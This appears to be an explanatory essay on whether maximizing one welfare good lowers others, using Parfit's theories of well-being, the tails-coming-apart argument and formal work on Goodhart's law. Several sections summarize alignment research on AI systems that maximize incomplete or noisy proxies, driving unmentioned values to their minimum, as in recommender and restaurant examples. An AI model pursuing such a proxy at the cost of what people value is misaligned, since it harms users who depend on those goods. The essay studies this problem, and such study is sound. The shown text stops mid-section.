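# Whether Maximizing One Welfare Good Leaves the Others Behind or Drives Them Down

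## The question, the three kinds of welfare good, and the possible answers

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. The usual candidates are pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and things such as health, knowledge and friendship that may benefit people whatever they feel or want. A welfare good is any of these. In ordinary lives they mostly rise and fall together. A long illness, for example, causes pain, disrupts plans and keeps people from their friends.

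It is less obvious what happens when someone maximizes a single good. That good is the pursued good, and any good to which the maximizer gives no weight is an unpursued good. The maximizer may be a person planning her own life or a government choosing a policy. The unpursued goods might rise along with the pursued good, stop rising while it continues to rise, or fall because maximizing it has used up the time, money or motivation that sustained them.

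### Three families of theory

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorted accounts of well-being into three families in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, and his division is still standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*.

Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Parfit doubted that all pleasures share a single feeling. He compared quenching a strong thirst, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and suggested that such experiences are alike in that the person wants them while having them.

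Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when what she wants actually happens. Suppose a woman strongly wants her friends not to deceive her, and they deceive her so skilfully that she never suspects. Her life goes worse on a desire theory, but not on a view that counts only experiences, because her experience is unchanged. Most desire theorists need to limit which desires count. Suppose she once met a sick stranger and hoped he would recover, and he does, but she never hears of it. Parfit thought it implausible that his recovery improves her life, so he preferred theories that count only desires about one's own life.

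Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Other lists add health and friendship.

For many lives it makes no difference which family of theories is right. A fifty-year-old schoolteacher might be in good health, enjoy most of her days, have the job and marriage she hoped for, read a lot and see her friends every week. A hedonist would rate her life highly for the enjoyment, a desire theorist for the fulfilled hopes, and an objective-list theorist for the health, reading and friends. Parfit wrote that a life goes extremely well on any theory if, for fifty years, someone is very happy, achieves great things, does much good, and loves and is loved by many people. *The philosophy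 of wellbeing* (2020), a short guide from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and raise well-being, makes the same point. It adds that how much the theories disagree in practice is an empirical question, and reports one gap between the usual measures, since a high income does more for people's satisfaction with their lives than for how they feel from moment to moment.

### Rival theories and competing goods

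Conflicts between theories of well-being are easy to confuse with conflicts between welfare goods. Theories conflict because they cannot all be the whole truth, while goods conflict, when they do, because they require the same time or money. If a man spends a year absorbed in a video game, enjoys it enormously and loses two friends, a hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree on those facts. They disagree about whether losing the friends is bad for him in itself or only because of the pleasure he will later miss. Whether the game caused him to lose the friends is a separate question that a theory of well-being can't be used to answer.

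The lists also overlap. Parfit (1984) pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that happiness is at least part of what makes a life go better on all three families of theory. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which things are good for people from the question of why they are good. A hedonist and a desire theorist might agree that pleasurable experiences are good for people but disagree about why, with the hedonist citing their pleasantness and the desire theorist citing the desires they satisfy. And because most people want health and friends, anyone trying to satisfy people's desires is already pursuing health and friendship to some extent.

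Some of this overlap holds by definition. If a pleasure just is an experience that the person wants to continue, then more pleasure always satisfies some desire, and the two can separate fully only when a person wants something beyond their own experience. Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer who wants above all that her books be as good as possible. She works so hard that she collapses from exhaustion and is badly depressed for a while. If she worked less, her books would be slightly worse but she would be happier. A hedonist concludes that she is working too much, while a desire theorist may conclude that she is not. But if she cared much less about the books, the work would bore her and she would be less happy than she is now. Her ambition therefore produces much of her pleasure, even though it also takes some away by making her overwork. Goods often help to produce one another in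 this way.

Parfit ended with a further possibility, that what is best for people is a composite of having worthwhile things and strongly wanting them. Knowledge, rational activity or love would have no value without any pleasure, and neither would pleasure in many other things. If that is right, maximizing one good could cause a serious loss even if the others did not fall, because pleasure would be worth little if people no longer took it in anything worth enjoying.

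### The feasible set and its frontier

Goods can crowd one another out only if some combinations of them are impossible. The feasible set contains every combination that the available resources allow. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). A combination is feasible when 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither good is below zero. On a graph with happiness on the horizontal axis and beauty on the vertical axis, the outer edge of the feasible set curves outward between the points where it meets each axis, at about 4.25. That edge is the frontier, or Pareto frontier, which consists of the feasible combinations in which no good can rise unless another falls.

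Three units each of happiness and beauty lie inside the frontier, because 8 + 8 is only 16. If we maximize happiness alone from there, it can rise to about 3.58 while beauty stays at three. Over that range the two goods decouple, meaning that the unpursued good stops rising as the pursued good rises, but the pursued good does not lower it. At 3.58 we reach the frontier, and from there happiness can rise only as beauty falls. This is a trade-off, in which the unpursued good falls because the pursued good rises.

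The exchange rate at a point on the frontier is the amount of beauty given up for one more unit of happiness. On this curve it is 2 to the power x − y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The rate is 1.5 where the path first meets the frontier, 4 where happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, and 19 where no beauty remains. Along the frontier, gaining the last two-thirds of a unit of happiness uses up all three units of beauty.

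A maximizer who gives beauty no weight has no reason to collect the free gains first and may squander beauty from the outset. The definition of a trade-off also requires that one good fall because the other rises. If a man's income rises and his health declines as he ages, it does not follow that the higher income harmed his health.

### Four things that can happen to the unpursued good

Research on Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, provides useful names for the possible outcomes. This research usually concerns a proxy, a simplified objective that someone maximizes in place of everything that matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.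 This is close to the distinction between decoupling and trade-off.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) draw finer distinctions in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They calculate the average of the goal among cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold, and examine how that average changes as the threshold rises. If pleasure is the proxy and friendship is the goal, this means measuring the average amount of friendship in increasingly pleasant lives.

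Friendship may keep rising towards its maximum, even when the correlation between the two goods shrinks to zero among the lives above the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. Friendship may instead level off, so that its average stays below some level short of the maximum, however high the threshold goes.

Friendship could also rise for a time and then fall back to its average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result about the scores that developers use to train language models. Their score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in the normal distribution, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the very highest scores nearly all result from large errors. The average true value among those cases approaches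 the average over all cases. It does not fall below that average, because a high score is never evidence of a low true value when the two parts are independent. Raising the threshold for selection changes which cases remain without making any single case worse, so this outcome counts as decoupling, although it looks like a decline on a graph.

Finally, friendship may end up below where it began. The extreme version is Majka and Elmhamdi's|

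 strong form, in which the average of the goal sinks to its lowest possible value. Kwa and colleagues mention this danger separately from their result about tails: pushing an imperfect score very hard can also lower the true value because the two compete for constrained resources.

Whether maximizing one good leaves the others behind or drives them down depends on how a person maximizes. The results about thresholds and tails describe her situation well if she is selecting among ready-made options, such as jobs or cities. If she instead shifts hours from one part of her week to another, she is moving across the feasible set, and this can drive down a good she isn't pursuing.

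### A fall from what?

Suppose a woman takes up running for pleasure. Her health rises from 5 to 8 points, then drops to 6 as she keeps running despite repeated injuries. Her health is now two points below its peak but one point above where it started, and it is still far from its minimum. Writers who say that one good "destroys" another do not always specify which comparison they mean.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that maximizes a proxy covering only some of the attributes a person cares about. Every attribute has a lower bound, and a constraint keeps them from all being high together. If the process settles at any point, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound there. They remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and an example from Neth shows why. Suppose two goods x and y add up to at most 5, neither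 can fall below zero, and overall value is x + 2y. Maximizing y alone gives five units of y and none of x, which is also the best feasible point overall.

Whether maximizing one good raises or lowers overall welfare can also depend on the starting point. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, let overall value be the sum of the two. Maximizing happiness alone always ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Starting from three units of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from two units of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, even though beauty falls from two units to none. Wherever the path starts, the final total is roughly 2.4 below the best feasible total of about 6.64, which has about 3.32 units of each good.

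### What is left to ask about the frontier

On the frontier, goods trade off by definition, since raising one must lower at least one other. If there are more than two goods, the rest need not fall. For example, pleasure may rise while health falls and knowledge stays the same. The definition doesn't settle which goods fall, or whether goods trade off away from the frontier.

One question is whether the maximizer reaches the edge at all. A person who sleeps badly for no good reason can gain pleasure, health and better company at once by sleeping well, and she may spend her whole life inside the edge, where gains like this remain. Another question is how much of one good she must give up to get more of another. Giving up one unit of beauty for one of happiness, as at the middle of the curve above, is very different from giving up nineteen.

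One point may also be best for every good. If happiness and beauty drew on separate budgets, so that each could reach 4 regardless of the other, the feasible set would be a square and its top right corner would be best for both. Even then, a maximizer of happiness alone could stop anywhere along the right-hand side, with anywhere from zero to four units of beauty, because happiness is the same at all of those points.

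## Why a good that is correlated with another lags behind at the extreme

One good can fall behind another even if the two never compete for anything. Suppose pleasure and friendship are two such goods, and people with more of one usually have more of the other. In a large population, the person with the most pleasant life will still rarely have the best friendships. Imperfect correlation is enough to produce this gap, but people can easily mistake it for a sign that one good is damaging the other.

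### The tallest men and the best players

Gregory Lewis set out the argument in *Why the tails come apart*, posted in 2014 under the name Thrasymachus. His first examples come from sport. Players in the NBA, the top American basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, so height helps. But many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league. The best tennis players serve very fast, but others have hit the fastest serves on record.

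Too much of a good thing may do harm. A very tall player may lose agility, and someone who practises little but the serve may neglect the rest of the game. Lewis guessed that hidden drawbacks like these are common, but he thought it would be odd if every gap at the extreme had its own. The tallest people are not the heaviest, for example, and the smartest parents do not have the smartest children.

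His general explanation doesn't require hidden costs. Suppose wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally, are independent and are normally distributed. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. Both groups have average conscientiousness overall. But the most conscientious of the ten is probably only about 1.5 standard deviations above average, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 is probably about 3 above, for a total of 6. So the richest person probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though the other group is richer on average.

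On a scatter plot, the points for two correlated traits usually form a tilted ellipse, which has no sharp corner at the top right. The ellipse's rightmost point lies a little below its highest point, so different people score highest on the two traits.

The two explanations predict different averages. If extreme height had hidden drawbacks that outweighed its benefits, average skill would fall among the very tallest men. If imperfect correlation is the only cause, average skill keeps rising with height, and Lewis would still bet on a man of 6 feet 11 against a man of 6 feet 4.

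### How far the second good lags

If two goods, A and B, follow a joint normal distribution, the lag is easy to calculate from their correlation, r. When both goods are measured in standard deviations from their averages, B averages r × A among people with a given amount of A, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

If the correlation between A and B is 0.5, which is strong by the standards of social science, people at +3 on A average +1.5 on B, with a standard deviation of √0.75, or about 0.87. Zero is 1.73 standard deviations below their average, so about 4 per cent of them have less B than the average person. +3 is equally far above their average, so another 4 per cent have at least as much B as A.

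| A | Average B | Gap | Share with below-average B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 28% |
| +2 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| +3 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 4% |
| +4 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 1% |

(Lewis's version of this calculation calls the 0.5 an R-square, which would mean that one good accounts for half the variation in the other. The figure he needs is r, and an r of 0.5 accounts for a quarter.)

The gap widens at every step, but B's average keeps rising with A, at half the rate. Someone who chose the most pleasant life available, without regard for friendship, would still get much more friendship on average than someone who chose at random.

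The formula describes a choice among existing lives. If a woman raises her own pleasure to +3, her friendships may improve by more than 1.5, stay the same or get worse.

### Alexander on happiness and ethics

In his 2018 Slate Star Codex essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander applied Lewis's idea to happiness and ethics. He noted that the list of the happiest countries depends on the question. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives, and Australia does well when the measure is low depression.

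Lewis's argument would lead us to expect different winners on related measures. But Alexander gives no correlations between the measures, and the rankings compare national averages, so we can't tell from them whether a person who finds more meaning in her life has to give up positive emotion for it.

He was mainly interested in what people mean by "happy". Children learn the word from cases where every measure gives the same answer, such as a millionaire with a loving family or a prisoner in chronic pain. Two people can therefore grow up giving different weights to life satisfaction and positive emotion without noticing. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they may disagree about whether it is happier than Finland.

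Alexander thought the same is true of moral theories. Nearly all of them imply that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they diverge when taken to the limit. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare, might require us to fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might require us to sing hymns forever.

He began to doubt his own metaphor because the person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, while a universe of drugged rats is an abomination by religious standards, nowhere near second best. He thought a better comparison was the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region.

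His doubt applies to welfare goods too. An ellipse summarizes lives people already lead. A powerful enough maximizer could create lives unlike any of them, and correlations among existing lives are weak evidence about these new ones.

### How the outcome depends on the tails

Even among existing options, the ellipse can mislead if extreme values are common. The formal work on this starts from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, M = G + error, where M is the measure that someone maximizes and G is the goal. In our case, M is pleasure, G is friendship, and the error is all the pleasure that comes from elsewhere, such as food, music or drugs. As before, we look at the cases in which M exceeds a rising threshold.

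A very high total can come from a high goal, a high error or some of each. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, point out that in a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. Because more extreme values become improbable so quickly, most high totals combine a fairly high goal with a fairly high error. With a heavy tail, extreme values become improbable more slowly. If the chance of exceeding a value falls with the cube of that value, about half of the values above four are also above five, and a huge total most likely comes from a single huge component.

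Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four cases. In the one they call "no Goodhart", the goal has a heavy tail and the error a light one. The highest totals of goal plus error come from high values of the goal, so the measure stays informative and the goal rises towards its maximum.

In the benign case, the goal and the error are both normally distributed. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When the sum of the goal and the error exceeds a high threshold m, the goal averages about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times m. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and the goal has three times the variance, the goal averages about three-quarters of m. This is the r × A rule in other units, so the goal keeps rising with the threshold.

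Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the benign result when the goal has a larger variance than the error, whether or not the two are dependent. But the formula requires only that a + c, the covariance of the goal with the measure, be positive. So if two goods follow a joint normal distribution and correlate positively in ordinary lives, selecting for one doesn't lower the average of the other, however strong the selection.

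In the weak case, the goal's average stays below its maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error follows an exponential distribution, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails. The expected further amount of an exponential error is the same however large the error already is. Once the threshold passes 1, the goal is therefore decoupled from it, and raising the threshold doesn't change the goal's average. If the error averages 0.1, the goal's average stays at about 0.9.

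### Two definitions of the strong case

If the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, instead of an exponential one, the goal's average rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls back towards 0.5, its value before any selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this effect strong because the goal and the measure become negatively correlated among the top cases.

The negative correlation arises because, when the error follows a power law, cases that need a larger error to pass the threshold also overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the density of the error falls with the fifth power of its size and the threshold is 10. A case with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and if it passes, its measure averages 13. A case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its measure averages 13.3. Among the cases that pass, those with lower goals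 therefore tend to have higher measures.

This result requires the error to be independent of the goal and to have a power-law tail with finite variance, while the goal must be bounded or have a thinner tail. If both follow power laws and the goal's tail is only slightly thinner, the correlation still turns negative, but the goal's average does not necessarily return to its starting value. Thomas and Kwa's proof that it does return requires the error's tail to be heavier by more than a linear factor. Kwa and colleagues found that the goal's average cannot fall below its starting value when the error is independent of the goal.

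If a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and its error has a power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive. With the same correlation but normal errors, they estimate that the measure becomes much less informative at about one case in fifty billion. When they gave both the goal and the error power-law tails, in an example with very small errors, the correlation turned negative only at around the top one in four million.

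The error must depend on the goal for Majka and El-Mhamdi's stricter strong case, in which the average goal falls to its minimum. In their example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. If the error's density is inversely proportional to the cube of its size and its smallest value is 1, the goal averages about 0.0001 above a threshold of 100. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because very large errors then occur only where the goal is even closer to zero.

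This might not show up in ordinary data. If the error in such an example has finite variance, we can shrink its scale until the correlation between the goal and the measure is as close to 1 as we like, and the goal will still fall to its minimum at the extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a similar example, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The error's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest, and since the goal has no lower bound, its average falls without limit as the measure rises.

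| Case | Tails and dependence | Average goal as the threshold rises | Outcome for an unpursued good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error | Rises to its maximum | Keeps rising |
| Benign | Both normal, goal with the larger variance; dependence allowed | Rises without limit | Keeps rising |
| Weak | Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Stops short of its maximum | Levels off |
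| Strong (2024 definition) | Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to its overall average | Falls back to average |
| Strong (2025 definition) | Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low | Sinks to its minimum | Ends below where it began |

The strong case of 2024 is only weak by the 2025 definitions. The difference matters for welfare goods because heavy tails alone can erase the friendship a person gains by selecting for pleasure, but they can't leave her with less friendship than average. She would end up below average only if the greatest pleasures occurred mainly in lives with little friendship, as they might if pleasure and friendship required the same hours.

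El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system in which users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, but the version that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539.

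Maier, Maier and David (2025) acknowledge in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this is a toy model and that the theorems hold only for particular families of distributions. They still regard the strong case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimization. A heavy-tailed error would be enough for the 2024 version of that claim, but the 2025 version also requires a reason to expect the largest errors where the goal's value is low.

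### Selecting people who do well overall

Selecting people on the total of two goods, rather than on one good as above, can make the goods negatively correlated among those selected, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Suppose pleasure and friendship are jointly normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. Among the 1 per cent of people with the highest combined scores, the correlation is about −0.55. This happens because someone with little friendship can be in that group only if she has a great deal of pleasure, and vice versa, not because either good has lowered the other in anyone's life.

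Researchers studying people who are flourishing overall could therefore find an apparent trade-off between pleasure and friendship where none exists. If they instead selected the top 1 per cent for pleasure alone, the correlation would shrink to about 0.18 but stay positive.

A recent dispute about talent concerns this point. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evidence on how top performers develop. According to Fortune (2026), the analysis drew on 19 studies of 34,000 high achievers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players, and found that peak performance correlates negatively with early performance at the highest adult levels. Michel Nivard argued in a reply, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), that the two correlate positively in the population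 and that selecting the elite makes the correlation negative.

Nivard's mechanism is real, but it depends on how the sample was selected. If early and adult performance followed a joint normal distribution, and adult performance alone decided who counted as elite, the correlation between them would weaken but stay positive. For it to become negative, early performance must also have helped decide who entered the sample.

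### When extremes stay together

Lewis's claim about record-holders has an exact version. For two normal variables with any correlation short of perfect, the chance that the same case holds both records shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Balkema and Nolde (2009), in *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities*, trace this to a 1959 result by the statistician Sibuya. The overlap between the top groups also shrinks as the groups become more extreme. With a correlation of 0.5, about 24 per cent of the people in the top 5 per cent for one good are also in the top 5 per cent for the other. For the top 1 per cent the figure is 13 per cent, and for the top 0.1 per cent it is 5 per cent, which is still more than fifty times what it would be if the two goods were unrelated.

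Balkema and Nolde show that the separation of extremes depends on light tails. Two distributions can have the same elliptical contours, yet the extremes separate in the light-tailed one and continue to occur together in the heavy-tailed one. Lewis's ellipse alone therefore doesn't show that extremes must separate.

Statisticians use the term tail dependence for the tendency of two variables' highest values to keep occurring together at the extreme. They measure it as the probability that a case in the top fraction for one variable is also in the same top fraction for the other, as that fraction shrinks towards zero. If this probability approaches zero, the overlap eventually disappears.

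A shared cause can keep the overlap from disappearing. Balkema and Nolde compare yearly high-water records at IJmuiden in the Netherlands, Harwich in England and New Orleans. Over two centuries, the five highest years at IJmuiden should include several of the five highest at Harwich, because the same North Sea storms raise the water at both. New Orleans floods for other reasons, so its five highest years should include few or none of theirs.

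But the shared cause must reach extremes often enough. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, treat a stock's return as β times the market's return plus independent noise. If the market and the noise are both normal, the tail dependence between stock and market is zero, however strong the market's influence. If both follow Student's t-distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, the tail dependence is 1/(1 + (σ/β)^ν), where σ is the scale of the noise relative to the market and ν is smaller for heavier tails. With ν = 3, this is 0.5 when σ equals β and about 0.89 when β is twice σ. *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* gives the general condition that the tail of the shared factor must be no thinner than that of the noise.

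Malevergne and Sornette checked their predictions against daily New York Stock Exchange returns from 1962 to 2000. The predictions agreed well with how often large losses in individual stocks coincided with the market's ten largest losses, although the October 1987 crash appeared to be an outlier.

Something similar may hold for welfare goods. If good health, for example, raises both pleasure and friendship, and a few people are far healthier than usual, the most pleasant lives might also be among the richest in friendship. But the stock-market evidence is about losses, so its closest parallel is a serious illness that damages both goods at once. The usual surveys cannot show whether welfare goods have heavy tails at the top, because their scales stop at 10.

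## How competition for a fixed resource drives an unpursued good down

Moving time, money or effort from one good to another can lower the first good, which selecting among existing lives cannot do. If a woman has sixteen waking hours and spends fifteen on whatever she enjoys most, she has one hour left for exercise and friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives shows what happens when a maximizer gives some goods no weight.

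### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote about a designer who gives a machine an incomplete goal. They begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. But the maximizer in their mathematics could equally be a person planning her own life.

The state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes. Each attribute measures something the person cares about, and she always prefers more of it. Here, each attribute can be the amount of one welfare good. A state is feasible if C, a function of the attributes, is zero or less. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so having more of any good uses more of the resource if the other goods stay the same. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

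The proxy strictly increases with each attribute it depends on, but it leaves out some attributes, which are called the unmentioned attributes. The maximizer changes the state gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path it takes.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. If all four are equal, each can reach 5. If the system instead maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and no attribute can fall below zero, revenue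 and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and diversity and community well-being end at zero.

### Why unmentioned attributes end at their lower bounds

For any cost function and proxy of this kind, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound wherever the process settles. This is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. To prove it, suppose the proxy includes pleasure but not friendship, and the process has settled on a state where friendship is above its lower bound. Lowering friendship slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and reduces the cost, because friendship was using some of the resource. Since the cost function is continuous, the freed resource is enough to raise pleasure by some small amount. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than the state on which the process settled. But the process settles only where the proxy is at its highest, so friendship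 can't have been above its lower bound.

The argument holds whatever the sizes of ε and δ. An agent that maximizes only pleasure will give up a large amount of friendship for a tiny amount of pleasure, and will keep doing so until no friendship is left.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) had already written in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for Edge.org, that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and we may care about one of those. He compared this to the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

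Russell wrote that an optimizer will "often" set the variables outside its objective to extreme values, which can be high or low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is more definite because it assumes that raising any attribute uses more of the resource. If better health made pleasure so much easier to obtain that it saved more of the resource than it used, a maximizer of pleasure would raise health. The assumption excludes that case, so the theorem applies only where an unpursued good is a net drain on the resource.

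Neth notes that the proof requires the proxy to increase with each attribute it includes, but doesn't require this of the person's true values. The proof therefore also covers someone who cares about only one thing but maximizes another because the two have been correlated in the past. Suppose a man cares only about his health but maximizes his daily step count because healthy people tend to walk more. If steps and health use the same limited time and energy, and he never stops maximizing steps, his health will fall to its lower bound, however strong the original correlation was. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations tend to disappear under optimization.

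Neth also stresses that the theorem implies little about timing. It concerns the state the process finally settles into, and a person might die long before the process gets there. In one of his examples, a university department maximizes its number of publications. Research improves at first, but then time runs short and the department starts submitting many variations of the same paper to journals. The theorem can't be used to predict when that change will happen. Events outside the maximizer's control could also keep an unmentioned attribute above its lower bound, although Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on them.

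Economists who study pay have found a milder version of this result. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) summarizes a 1991 finding by Holmström and Milgrom that when some tasks are easier to measure than others, rewarding the measured tasks can lead workers to shift effort away from valuable tasks that nobody measures. The fixed resource here is the worker's effort. The result is milder because workers may move only some of their effort, while a perfect maximizer of the measured tasks would move all of it.

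### Happiness and beauty, starting from two units of each

In Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. We can think of 2ˣ as the amount of the resource that happiness uses and 2ʸ as the amount that beauty uses. Two units of each good use 4 + 4 = 8 units of the resource, leaving 12 unused.

Happiness can rise to 4 units on the unused resource alone. It then uses 16 units of the resource and beauty still uses 4, so none is left. Up to this point, raising happiness has not lowered beauty, which has stayed at 2 units.

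Happiness can rise further only by taking some of the resource that beauty uses. Cutting beauty from two units to none reduces its resource use from 4 to 1, which frees 3 for happiness. Happiness can then use 19 instead of 16, which raises it from 4 to about 4.25. Two units of beauty are therefore given up for only about a quarter of a unit of happiness. Nearly nine-tenths of the total rise in happiness came before this trade-off, with no loss of beauty.

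A maximizer indifferent to beauty might reduce it needlessly from the start, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an efficient maximizer, which moves an attribute away from its starting value only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. An efficient maximizer of happiness would leave beauty at 2 until happiness reached 4. It would never raise beauty, because that would use up the resource without adding happiness. So in this model an unpursued good can hold steady or fall but can't rise.

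The shape of the frontier determines how much of one good is lost for the last gains in the other. Suppose happiness and beauty could add up to at most 5. If a person again started with two units of each, happiness could rise to 3 without any loss of beauty, and giving up both units of beauty would then add two more units of happiness. Beauty would still end at zero, but the person would get eight times as much happiness in exchange as in the previous example.

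### Goods that draw on separate budgets

The proof works only if the resources freed by giving up some friendship can be used for pleasure. Suppose a man's pleasures depend only on his money and his friendships only on his free evenings. If he cancels dinner at a friend's house, he gains an evening but no money, so he can't buy any more pleasure. And he can spend every spare pound on concerts and good food without seeing his friends any less.

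In the model, cost no longer strictly increases with every attribute. Once he has spent all his money, giving up friendship does not let him get more pleasure, so the step in the proof where the cost falls is no longer valid. Maximizing pleasure therefore gives him no reason to neglect his friends, though he may still do so.

Budgets that look separate are often connected. If the man's employer offers paid overtime, he can work evenings for money and spend it on pleasure, so pleasure and friendship compete for his evenings. How far friendship falls depends on how many evenings he can work. If he has twelve free evenings a month and overtime is available on only four, maximizing pleasure takes those four from his friends and leaves them the other eight.

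Someone trying to get as much pleasure as possible has much more reason to look for resources to divert from other goods than someone who wants only slightly more pleasure. Goods that seem independent in ordinary life may therefore start to compete when a person tries to maximize one of them.

### When the neglected good has some weight

Giving a good a small weight can be as bad as giving it none. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to objectives that include every attribute a person cares about and differ from her values only in the rates at which they trade one attribute for another. They prove that when the feasible set is bounded, every point on the frontier is the single best point for some such objective. This includes the ends of the frontier, where one attribute may be at its minimum.

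In one example, a machine runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective depends on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. An objective can rise with both and still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and completely sacrifices customer satisfaction.

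To find how small a weight has to be in Neth's example, suppose someone maximizes w × happiness + beauty, so that a unit of happiness counts w times as much as a unit of beauty. She moves along the frontier towards more happiness as long as gaining one more unit means giving up less than w units of beauty, and stops where the exchange rate equals w.

| Weight on happiness (w) | Happiness | Beauty |
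|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 |

At a weight of 4, beauty still ends at two units. At a weight of 19 or more, it ends at zero, as it would if she did not care about it.

Because the frontier is curved, each further unit of happiness takes away more beauty than the one before, which protects beauty at the smaller weights. If the only limit were that the two goods add up to at most 5, each unit of happiness would always replace exactly one unit of beauty. Any weight on happiness above 1, even 1.01, would then lead to five units of happiness and no beauty. Cross and colleagues say that the danger depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set. They acknowledge that they have proved only that harmful objectives exist, and have not estimated how likely anyone is to end up with one.

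### Where the maximizer starts

Competition for a resource determines where an unpursued good ends up, but the good may not start to fall at once. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximizing a proxy raises the true goal less than maximizing the goal itself would, is true almost by definition. The second, that the true goal eventually falls, requires a further assumption.

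In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth looked for an assumption under which pushing up a measure lowers the goal it stands for. Random error in the measure is not enough, because under a wide range of assumptions, pushing up a noisy measure still raises the goal on average.

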